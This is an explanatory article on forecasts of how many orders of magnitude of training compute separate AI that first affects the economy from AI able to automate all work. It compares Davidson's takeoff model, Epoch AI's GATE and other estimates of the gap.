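# How much more training compute separates AI that first affects the economy from AI that can automate all work

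## What is the compute gap, and between which two points is it measured?

The compute gap is how much more computation it takes to train AI that can do all human work than to train AI that first has a noticeable effect on the economy. Forecasters express it as a multiple, so a gap of a thousand means the stronger system takes a thousand times as much computation to train. The idea comes from forecasts that treat the size of the gap separately from the speed of progress across it. That speed depends on how quickly developers buy more computing power and how quickly chips and training methods improve, so two forecasters can agree on the gap and still disagree about how many years it will take to close.

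The two recurring estimates of the gap, factors of about 10,000 and about ten billion, often measure different gaps because they start from different points. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the smaller figure, starting from AI able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. The larger figure appears in a reader's comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay by the forecaster Matthew Barnett. The reader took Barnett's forecast to centre on ten billion times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 is an earlier starting point than Davidson's, since he judged in 2023 that AI could not yet take over even 1% of cognitive work.

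### Compute and effective compute

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training is the phase in which a model learns from data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP it takes. FLOP per second is a speed, though specialists sometimes blur the speed and the total. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² in a year. The largest training run that Davidson knew of in 2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a hundred such chips running at full speed would perform in a year.

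The gap covers the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it afterward, which is known as inference. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it at will, but running it takes compute every time.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Four OOMs are a factor of 10,000, and ten are a factor of ten billion. Forecasters like OOMs because they can add them instead of multiplying the factors.

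Developers can also get the same result from fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE* found that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute includes this progress. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. If a developer trains for the same length of time on ten times as many chips, with algorithms ten times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two OOMs. Davidson uses 2020 as his base year. As an illustration, he says one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

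The gap in OOMs is log₁₀(C₂/C₁), where C₁ is the effective compute needed to train AI at the start point and C₂ is the effective compute needed to train AI capable of full automation. If the weaker system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and the stronger one would take 10³⁶, the gap is six OOMs.

Both of those training runs are hypothetical. Nobody could have paid for 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020, and the definition only makes sense if some finite amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of that year. Davidson assumes it would have been, given two to five years for experts of 2020 to experiment with the extra compute and design the run. For someone who thinks full automation needs a discovery that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the gap is undefined rather than larger. A milder weakness, which Epoch AI concedes in *GATE*, is that the measure leaves out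 the supply and quality of data and reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, though a new method may help a huge training run much more than a small one.

### Where the count starts

Davidson measures AI's economic effect by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. He defines a cognitive task broadly, as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. When a plumber fixes a leak, for example, looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what the hands should do next are all cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not.

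Tasks differ in importance, so each is weighted by the share of all earnings from work in 2020 that people earned while doing it. World output is around $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to labour, so if people earned $50 billion while proofreading, proofreading would count for 0.1%. The fixed year matters because new tasks keep appearing and because pay for a task tends to fall once machines do it. Davidson guesses that people have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of which were farm work, but they have not come close to automating everything people do now.

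By the same arithmetic, AI able to do 1% of tasks could add about $500 billion a year to world output, and AI able to do 20% could add about $10 trillion. Davidson starts the gap at 20%. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving could push AI past that mark without much progress elsewhere. He thought 50% was too high, because AI that capable might already be transforming the economy. He calls the choice fairly arbitrary, and nothing in particular happens at 20%.

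Other start points are defined by economic measures. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests calling AI's effect significant once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, which he calculates is equal to the pay for about 10% of tasks. He also considers the point when world economic growth passes 5% a year, up from about 3% recently, excluding rebounds from wars or disasters. By his figures, the five-year average growth rate last exceeded 5% in 1974. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, similarly ask when growth will stay above 5% for a couple of years in a row.

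The choice of starting point changes the answer a lot. Davidson's median guess is that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The gap from the largest training run of 2022 to that level is between eleven and twelve OOMs, but Davidson finds a gap of four in the same forecast.

The *Takeoff speeds report* supports a crude extrapolation of how much compute separates AI that can do 1% of tasks from AI that can do 20%. Market estimates suggested that the value of AI doubled about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in each two-year period. If 2022 models could do 1% of tasks, which is a generous assumption, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings, or about four OOMs. Measuring the gap from 1% instead of 20% would therefore add about four OOMs. This estimate is weak, since Davidson did not know how reliable the market figures were,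 and value per OOM may well rise as AI improves. It is still reason enough to check where each gap starts before comparing an estimate of four OOMs with one of ten.

### Where the count ends

Full automation means AI that can do every task in a stated set, and the set varies too. Davidson's end point is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrow ones working together.

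Some forecasters refer instead to remote work, which is easier to picture. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate between three forecasters from November 2023, Habryka asked when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Erdil, who also took part, has elsewhere used a wider version that covers any job a person could do remotely, whether or not anyone does. His 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses the full automation of remote work as its milestone. Both versions require less of AI than Davidson's, which counts a plumber's second-by-second decisions as cognitive tasks even though nobody can do a plumber's job from home.

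The widest set of tasks includes physical work. *GATE* does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, so full automation in that model covers both. This fits what Barnett tells Erdil in their podcast, that he expects most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work of both kinds, such as extracting resources, manufacturing and routine maintenance, and only a small part from brilliant research. He suggests testing whether a machine can assemble IKEA furniture. Physical work also requires robots, and a measure of training compute does not account for building them.

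*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update to another forecasting model, describes both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE as forecasting the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation. But their endpoints differ, because 100% means all cognitive tasks in Davidson's model and all labour in GATE.

How many orders of magnitude the choice of end point adds is a matter of judgement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, on which Davidson built, gave a median estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP to train AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Davidson added one order of magnitude for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, because he thought this was harder. He made no comparable estimate for physical work.

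### What AI can do and what people use it for

Davidson's 20% and 100% marks refer to what AI is able to do, which may come years before anyone uses it for that work. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI that could write a presentation only after a firm had spent five years reorganising its files would not meet this definition.

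For AI to readily *automate* a task, it must pass that test and there must be enough chips to run it at scale. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion a day of comparable quality. If AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy of it, it would automate almost nothing. The compute gap compares what AI can readily perform, while Davidson's estimates in years concern what it could readily automate. In his simulations, a shortage of chips for running AI seldom delays automation, so AI can usually automate tasks at about the same time as it can perform them.

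In an essay with the same title as his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them. He guesses that going from actually automating 20% of tasks to more than 95% would take about ten years, if the AI reliably does what people intend. Adoption would be slower because new technologies often take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions.

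Start points based on dollars or growth measure how much AI is used, while the 20% mark measures what it can do. If AI didn't add its first $5 trillion a year until long after it could have, developers would have trained larger models in the meantime, and the best of these would already be much closer to full automation. The gap from an economic effect to an ability would therefore be smaller than the gap between two abilities. It could even be negative, if AI could do all work before it had added much to the economy.

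Economic growth is also an uncertain guide to when AI can automate all work. Erdil and Barnett often use growth of 30% a year as a sign that AI has transformed the economy. Barnett says that even if AI matched humans at everything and ran cheaply, he would be only 70 to 80% sure of growth that fast. So his median date for 30% growth is several years later than his date for AI that can match humans at everything.

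### Inside view and outside view

The compute gap is part of an inside-view forecast, which predicts an event from a model of what causes it. In this model, more effective compute produces more capable AI, which takes over more tasks. An outside view instead relies on past frequencies or long-run trends. World output has never grown at close to 30% a year, so such growth seems far off from that record alone. Erdil recalls that before he studied AI, when he relied only on the outside view, he might have said it was about 200 years away. By the time of the podcast with Barnett, he expected growth to reach a lower threshold, 5% a year, in 30 to 40 years.

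An outside view can also start from AI itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu prefer to ask how many core abilities AI still lacks, and how many it gained while training compute grew over the past decade. They reject the conclusion that full automation is centuries off. AI has automated a very small share of the economy, and extending that trend, as the economist Robin Hanson likes to do, would put full automation that far away.

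Most forecasters rely on more than one view, and the weight they give each can matter more than any number inside the model. In the debate that Habryka moderated, Erdil gave a 50% chance that people looking back in 30 years would find that Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. He distrusts arguments with wild conclusions, partly because a clever person can argue equally well for the opposite. Another participant replied that models and debate are better guides to whether a conclusion is true than how wild it seems. Erdil's median forecast for the automation of remote jobs was 40 years away, and Cotra's was 13. He said that if he fully accepted the compute-based picture, his forecast would more or less match hers. Most of the 27-year difference therefore came from his doubt that compute is the right thing to count, and a more precise estimate of the gap would not have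 removed that doubt.

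## How do models turn training compute into automated tasks?

A forecaster who measures AI progress in effective compute needs a rule that converts the size of a training run into the share of tasks AI can automate. Every such rule specifies the compute at which AI begins to take over tasks, the compute at which it can do all of them, and a curve that joins these two points. The gap is the distance between the points, and the curve shows how much automation each order of magnitude of compute adds.

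Forecasters usually estimate the training compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap, then subtract to find the compute at which AI first affects the economy. For example, Davidson's estimates of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation and a gap of four orders of magnitude imply that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10³² FLOP. So if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a larger gap means that AI affects the economy earlier, but does not by itself delay full automation.

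### Straight-line curves

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation Davidson built with Epoch AI, interpolates between 20% and 100% of tasks. The simplest interpolation is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each order of magnitude then adds 20 percentage points, so AI can do 40% of tasks at 10³³ FLOP, 60% at 10³⁴ and 80% at 10³⁵. The increase is slower below 20%, with about two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20% in the model, so AI can do 1% of tasks at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

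Epoch AI wrote a similar curve into *GATE* as a formula with three parts:

- f = f₀ when C is no more than T/10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C × 10^Δ / T) / Δ when C is between T/10^Δ and T
- f = 1 when C is more than T

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start of the simulation, T is the compute needed for full automation, and Δ is the gap. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for how long the trained model can run on each task. The curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. Epoch AI chose this shape because it is easy to work with, and says any other function could be used in the model instead.

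By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI sets the gap as a fraction, 0.55 by default, of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it puts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Automation stays at 10% until training runs reach about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude.

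The fraction of 0.55 comes from a guess about timing. Epoch AI cites earlier studies suggesting that AI could become able to automate a substantial amount of work over the following decade, and estimates that the largest training runs would reach 10^30.5 FLOP after a decade of growth at recent rates. The gap is the distance from there to full automation. The suggested range is 0.4 to 0.8. The low end assumes that two extra orders of magnitude of compute take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. The high end assumes that automation starts to rise after two orders and needs all the remaining orders to finish. With the default T, these fractions give gaps of 4.3 and 8.6 orders. This is a reasonable way to set a parameter, but the resulting figure of about six orders is weak independent evidence of the gap's size.

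The starting 10% is also less comparable with Davidson's percentages than it looks, because it mostly reflects older automation. Epoch AI derives it partly from the share of world output that went to computer chips by the 2000s, and partly from a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that about 10% of the task content of production changed between 1987 and 2017. Davidson's weights come from 2020 earnings, so work that machines had already taken over by then hardly counts on his scale.

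### From tasks to output

The automation curve is the second of *GATE*'s three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute by buying chips and funding research that improves both chips and algorithms. The third combines the work of people and machines with physical capital to calculate world output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight divides spending to maximise people's consumption over time. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending instead follows growth rates that Davidson chose, which jump once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, the point at which he expects investors to "wake up".

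In both models, tasks complement each other, so output doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks that AI can do. In an Epoch AI example with moderate complementarity, if machines supplied unlimited labour for a third of tasks and labour on the others stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of only 2.25, because the remaining tasks would limit it. Epoch AI's default setting assumes slightly stronger complementarity. AI could therefore do a fair share of tasks and still raise output only modestly compared with full automation.

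Automating work also takes compute to run the trained AI. *GATE* expresses this compute as a number of "digital workers", meaning how many people it would take to do the same amount of a task. The easiest tasks need at least 10¹⁵ FLOP a year per digital worker and the hardest 10²⁴. Epoch AI assumes that about 10²⁸ FLOP a year was available at the start of 2025. Even with a model able to do the hardest tasks, that would have supported only 10,000 digital workers on them, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion. Chips would have to become far more plentiful before AI able to do every task could automate all work. In both models, though, the growth that makes the huge training runs possible also supplies chips for running AI. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone can train AI able to do all cognitive tasks, the world could run about ten trillion copies of it.

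Such an abundance would make it possible to use less training compute, because a model often does better if it can spend longer on a problem, for example by writing many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating and ranking 100 solutions to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in running compute can by default replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a factor of about 300 in training compute. The AI that fully automates the economy could thus come from a training run 2.5 orders of magnitude smaller than T.

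Davidson thinks this trade-off could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including it in the Full Takeoff Model brings his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of his report commented on a version of the model with the trade-off switched off and considered this a serious fault, since developers will very probably make the trade. It is less clear whether the trade-off narrows the gap between the training compute needed for 20% automation and for 100%. If running models for longer reduces both requirements by the same factor, the gap stays the same. It narrows only if developers can run models for much longer near the end than they could near the start. Davidson expects chips to be abundant, which suggests that they could.

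### A curve that may never reach the top

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh break all human work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the compute a machine needs to perform each task. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially. The automation curve is the share of tasks below that threshold.

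These models divide work into small tasks because whole jobs change too much. "Prompt engineering" did not exist before chatbots, but its steps did: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A task that feels easy to a person may be complex for a machine, and vice versa. Walking over rough ground feels effortless but takes a machine a great deal of computation, while adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of perhaps billions.

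The shape of the curve depends on whether the complexity of the tasks people do has an upper limit. If it does, the threshold eventually passes the most complex task and automation is complete. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain unautomated, so the compute gap to full automation is infinite.

For their business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very complex tasks. With a steadily growing threshold, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks in each period. Suppose each order of magnitude of training compute automates a fifth of the tasks that are left. Automation reaches 20% after the first order, 36% after the second and 49% after the third. It reaches 89% after ten orders and just under 99% after twenty, but never 100%. Someone who saw only the first order or two could easily mistake this for a straight line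 and forecast full automation after five.

The case for a limit is that human brains do all of this work with finite computing power, which is a good reason to think a finite machine could do it too. But Korinek and Suh measure the compute for *performing* a task, whereas the gap concerns the compute for *training*. We can infer little from the brain's finite computing power about how much training a machine would need to match it. They also don't try to determine where the limit lies. For the two scenarios with full automation, they take a May 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI on a par with people might be 5 to 20 years away, and fit the distribution of tasks to those dates.

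### How much training would be enough for everything?

Both Davidson and Epoch AI take the upper end of their curves from "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's report that used biology to estimate training requirements. *GATE* cites an earlier example of this idea, a 1976 estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the part of the brain that handles vision was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for the same job. At the usual rate of progress in chips, machines would catch up after about 40 years. Computer vision was indeed impressive by 2016, but this is only one success, and it concerns only vision.

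Bio Anchors starts from the brain's computing speed, which Joseph Carlsmith put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 2020 report. At that speed, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. A training run of that size would be enough if AI could learn as efficiently as a child, and developers had already passed that size by 2022. But a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and AI needs far more examples. The higher estimates are therefore based on how many examples a brain-sized model would need with existing training methods, and how much computation each example would take.

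The answer depends mostly on what Cotra calls the horizon length, which is how long the model has to "think" for each example. Predicting the next word of a text takes a moment, but learning to manage a project might require working on one for a month before finding out whether it went well. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so the assumed horizon length can change the estimate by more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson's essay gives the requirement as 10³⁸ FLOP or more with long horizons.

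The computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry is a rough upper limit on the compute needed to train an AI with human-level intelligence, since evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error. Training could still take more, because evolution may have been lucky or may have had a richer environment. Bio Anchors gave this a 10% chance, which Davidson lowered to 4%.

Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can automate all work is 10³⁶ FLOP. That is ten times Cotra's and a trillion times what a person's brain computes by the age of 30. Davidson guesses that such an AI would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and at that speed 10³⁶ FLOP would take about three trillion years.

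Many people find that too high, so Davidson repeated his simulations with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP. The reviewer, who distrusts comparisons between brains and artificial networks, would not be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections. That would put the necessary size within a factor of ten of the models of the time. *GATE* allows anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This range for the upper end of the gap spans eight orders of magnitude, which is wider than most estimates of the gap itself.

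The size of the gap depends partly on how much training compute full automation requires. The gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to full automation, so a low requirement rules out a large gap. If the requirement is high because some tasks need long horizons, AI will probably be able to do other tasks much earlier, which makes the gap large. Davidson therefore pairs a requirement of 10³³ FLOP with a gap of three orders of magnitude, 10³⁶ with four and 10³⁹ with six.

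The compute estimates also assume algorithms from different years. Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, while a multiple of GPT-4's compute, such as the factor of ten billion that a reader took from Barnett's forecast, assumes 2023 algorithms. *GATE* sets algorithmic efficiency to one at the start of 2025, but its default of 10^36.5 FLOP comes from Cotra's report, which assumed 2020 algorithms. According to Epoch AI's own summary of the research, the compute needed for a given result halves about once a year. Over five years that is a factor of 32, so 10^36.5 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would be equivalent to about 10³⁵ with 2025 algorithms. Because the gap is a fixed fraction of the distance to T, this correction would also reduce the gap from 5.9 orders of magnitude to about 5.1.

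### Converting between start points

The size of a gap depends on the level of automation at which it starts. Suppose automation rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten orders of magnitude of training compute. AI reaches 20% after two orders, and going from 20% to 100% takes the other eight. A ten-order gap measured from zero is therefore an eight-order gap by Davidson's definition, which starts at 20%.

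By Davidson's figures, going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more training compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four, for a total of six from 1% to 100%.

| Curve | From the low start to 100% | From 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Even rise over ten orders | 10 orders (from zero) | 8 orders |
| Davidson, best guess | 6 orders (from 1%) | 4 orders |
| *GATE*, default values | 5.9 orders (from 10%) | 5.3 orders |

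Different starting points explain only part of the disagreement between the estimates of four and ten orders of magnitude. Measured from a similar start, the estimates are either six and ten or four and eight, depending on which one is adjusted. Either way, they still differ by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000 in training compute.

The conversions are rough. The market values that Davidson collected suggested four orders of magnitude from 1% to 20%, not two, which would make his total from 1% eight. The figure of 5.3 for *GATE* accepts its 10% starting point as given. If one ignores the tasks that machines had taken over by 2025 and measures from the point where AI can do 20% of the rest, 4.8 orders remain, which is closer to Davidson's four. However, Epoch AI defines the gap fraction with 20% as the lower point, although the curve begins to rise from 10%. Under that definition,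 all 5.9 orders would lie above 20%.

These estimates also assume that the share of tasks automated rises linearly with each order of magnitude of training compute. On the Pareto curve, each order of magnitude instead automates a fifth of the remaining tasks, so going from 1% to 20% automation takes about one order of magnitude and going from 20% to 90% takes more than nine.

### Can one number rank every task?

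Every curve here assumes that tasks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty and that AI moves up the ranking as effective compute grows. Moravec drew this as a landscape in which the height of the land shows how hard a task is for machines. Arithmetic and chess are low down, science and art are near the peaks, and AI's ability is a flood that slowly covers them all. Davidson uses this picture to explain his gap. The reviewer makes it more exact by having the area of land represent the size of the market for a kind of work, and altitude represent how difficult that work is for AI compared with the people who do it for a living, in orders of magnitude. The full gap is then the difference in altitude between the highest and lowest points. A straight-line curve means that there is equal land at every altitude, and the endless tail in Korinek and Suh's first scenario means that the land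 rises without limit.

A single measure of effective compute can predict which tasks AI will automate only if it tracks ability across all tasks. Ege Erdil offers chess as a counterexample. Chess software improved for decades, and better algorithms contributed about as much as faster computers did. Measured by chess performance, effective compute therefore rose enormously, but the gains were limited to chess and did not bring general AI closer.

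The same problem affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of the early evidence came from ImageNet, a test in which programs recognise objects in photographs. Researchers can improve their scores with better general learning methods or with tricks that help only on ImageNet. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett points out that a rate measured on any one task will therefore tend to overstate general progress. A forecaster who uses such a rate will expect developers to cross the gap too quickly.

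Barnett nevertheless defends compute as the main measure, and his best evidence is language models. After being trained once on a huge mixture of text, they do well on many different tasks with little or no extra training, so progress looks much broader than it did with chess software. Some abilities do appear suddenly as models grow, but he argues that this happens mostly on narrow tasks with all-or-nothing answers, such as working out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Most valuable work combines many skills, and average scores on broad collections of test questions have risen smoothly with scale. This supports a smooth curve but doesn't show how steep it is, because nobody knows how many points on a test correspond to a percentage point of the world's work.

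Davidson calls his model one-dimensional and thinks this makes its forecasts too fast. His essay lists features that make a task easier for AI than for people: plenty of training data, answers that are easy to check, a need for memory or unbroken attention, and mistakes that do little harm. Tasks without these features may be far harder for AI even when they are no harder for people. If so, AI could do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest, and the gap would be wider than comparisons along a single scale of intelligence suggest. The reviewer agrees, and notes that AI passed through the entire range of human ability in some fields before reaching the bottom of that range in others.

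A separate objection to multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is that a better algorithm may help more at larger scales. The reviewer cites a comparison of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The two performed equally well at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and transformers' errors fell faster as compute grew. If those trends continued, a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match an LSTM trained with ten times as much, and at 10³⁶ FLOP the advantage would be about 1,400-fold. Nobody has tested either design at anything like 10³⁶ FLOP, so the second figure is only an illustration.

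The gap may depend on the base year. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed at both ends by the same factor, the gap stays the same. But one more improvement like the step from LSTMs to transformers would shrink a gap of four orders of magnitude to 3.4, and a gap of ten to 8.5. *GATE* notes that some advances, such as training a small model to copy a large one, widen the gap instead. They reduce the compute needed for existing abilities but do little to extend them, so the compute needed to first affect the economy falls more than the compute needed to automate all work.

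Data may matter most when AI is close to automating all work. Barnett expects compute to be the main constraint for office work, where skills carry over well from one task to another. He is less sure about robotics, because what a robot learns in simulation often fails in the real world. He also thinks a shortage of good data for some essential tasks is a more likely obstacle than a general shortage of text. More training compute would do little to automate those tasks until someone had collected the data.

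## What evidence puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude?

Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise. Comparisons of how much compute AI needs for different tasks suggest a gap of about five orders, while comparisons between brains of different sizes suggest two or three. All the evidence is indirect, because when he made the estimate nobody had trained AI that could do even 20% of cognitive tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls his conclusions very tentative and says that a gap of one order or eight wouldn't surprise him.

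### How large could the gap be?

Davidson's median requirement for full automation is 10³⁶ FLOP, between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude more than the largest training run of 2022. The gap must be smaller than that, because the AI of 2022 was far from able to do 20% of tasks. After trying GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, and reading studies of how performance grows with compute, Davidson judged that reaching 20% would take more than 10²⁷ FLOP and probably more than 10²⁸. Extrapolating from market values, he put the requirement above 3 × 10²⁸. These three lower bounds limit the gap to at most 9, 8 and 7.5 orders of magnitude, respectively.

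So if full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap counted from 20% must be smaller than ten orders of magnitude. A gap of ten orders would require full automation to take more compute, or the count to start earlier. If 10³⁰ FLOP were enough for full automation, Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to two or three orders.

### How much do tasks differ in difficulty?

The gap exists because some tasks need much more training compute than others, so the most direct evidence compares tasks. Davidson uses projections by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a range of standard tests to much larger training runs. If scores keep rising by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute, models need about four orders of magnitude more compute to pass 90% on the hardest test than on the easiest. If scores follow an S-shaped curve instead,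 the difference is about five orders of magnitude.

Davidson then leaves out one test, in which the model completes a text, because this is almost exactly what it was trained to do. That brings the distance to about four orders of magnitude. He subtracts another order, leaving three, because of Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the AI company DeepMind. Its developers had found a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, so performance should rise faster with compute than it did for the early GPT models. He adds two orders back because paid work varies much more than these tests do. All of the tests involve language, and researchers chose them partly because they were about the right difficulty for the models of the time.

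The result is five orders of magnitude, two of which come from a guess about how varied the economy is. That figure could be too low. Finnveden's projections leave out the test on which models did worst, so the distance between the easiest and hardest tests is probably larger than four or five orders. The figure could also be too high, because that distance starts from the first test, while Davidson's gap starts when AI can already do a fifth of the work. If the tests were spread evenly over four orders, only 3.2 of those orders would lie above the 20% mark.

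The training method can matter as much as the task. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. DeepMind used this method for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is over four orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train GPT-1, a language model of similar size, with 117 million parameters.

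Part of the reason is that AlphaStar had to play for longer before getting feedback on its decisions. It also trained against a league of other versions of itself, and its training data was noisier. If some valuable work needs reinforcement learning and other work needs only language modelling, the gap could exceed four orders of magnitude, and the extra compute for reinforcement learning might add to the differences between language tasks. Davidson believes that other reinforcement-learning systems show the same pattern, but he gives figures only for this pair.

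Horizon length, the time a model has to work on each training example, could widen the gap even further. If AI could do the first fifth of all work after training on one-second examples but needed year-long examples to do the rest, the gap would be at least 7.5 orders of magnitude, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson expects a smaller difference, closer to ten seconds versus a month, which suggests a gap of more than five orders. He gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept, or that it would differ much between the AI at the two ends of the gap.

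The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued against the idea more directly in the 2023 debate that Habryka moderated. He expected developers to do most of the training on short examples and add a small number of long ones at the end. His illustration was 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If each prediction covers about a second, the two parts use the same amount of compute. The long tasks would then double the training compute, whereas the horizon argument implies they would multiply it by a million. Cotra, who had introduced horizon length, replied that she now agreed with him on this point. Kokotajlo's numbers were guesses too, but if Cotra had largely stopped relying on horizon length by late 2023, it is poor support for a gap above five orders of magnitude.

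### How much compute does it take to master one task?

Davidson also looks at how much more compute it takes for AI to go from mediocre to excellent at a single kind of task. GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as many operations as GPT-2's, and he assumes that better algorithms contributed another factor of three, so effective compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. He guesses that once AI can do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would enable it to do all of them. This gives a gap of five orders of magnitude, or four after allowing for Chinchilla.

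He checks this guess against studies that test models on large sets of questions from many subjects. Increasing training compute by two orders of magnitude typically raised their scores by 10 to 40%. That is consistent with his guess, but also with a gap half or twice as large.

The board game Go gives a much smaller estimate. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur in Elo, a rating based on results against other rated players. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so covering that range would take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. But intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play, and starting from just below professional level cuts the range to about 1,400 points, which would take AlphaGo 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

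*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that none of this is evidence about the gap, and rates the problem as highly severe. AI's progress has been so uneven that the range of human ability within one field is little guide to the distance between fields. The range can overstate the gap, because it includes people nobody would pay to do the work and reflects practice as well as ability. It can also greatly understate the gap, since a program might go from beginner to world champion at Go with ten times the compute and still need several more orders of magnitude to run a business.

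Davidson partly accounts for this in his published estimate. He starts the Go range near the professional level and says that a single domain understates the gap, especially if it is one game. His best guess from this kind of evidence is therefore about five orders of magnitude, although the estimates are four from language models and one from Go. But he raises the figure because tasks differ in how hard they are for AI, which his comparison between tasks was already meant to measure. The within-domain estimate partly repeats the between-task estimate, so it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as confirmation.

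### Brain size

The main argument for a gap below four orders of magnitude is based on comparing human and chimpanzee brains. Humans do all paid cognitive work, and a chimpanzee could do very little of it. But a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and slightly more than three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. Davidson allows another factor of three for improvements in how the brain works, which he compares to better software. So roughly ten times as much effective brainpower was apparently enough to take primates from almost no economic use to general competence.

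He converts this into training compute in two ways. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recipe increase data in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train. That suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. Alternatively, training compute might correspond to all the computing a brain does during the years of learning. Humans and chimpanzees learn for about the same length of time, so the human brain's tenfold advantage gives a gap of only one order of magnitude.

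A rat's brain has about a hundredth as many synapses as a human's, and with an allowance for software the difference is perhaps a thousandfold. Davidson doesn't think it absurd that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. Starting from rats would put the gap higher, at four to six orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, and his best guess from animals is three orders. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of animal, which in turn depends on imagining which cognitive tasks each species could have evolved to do.

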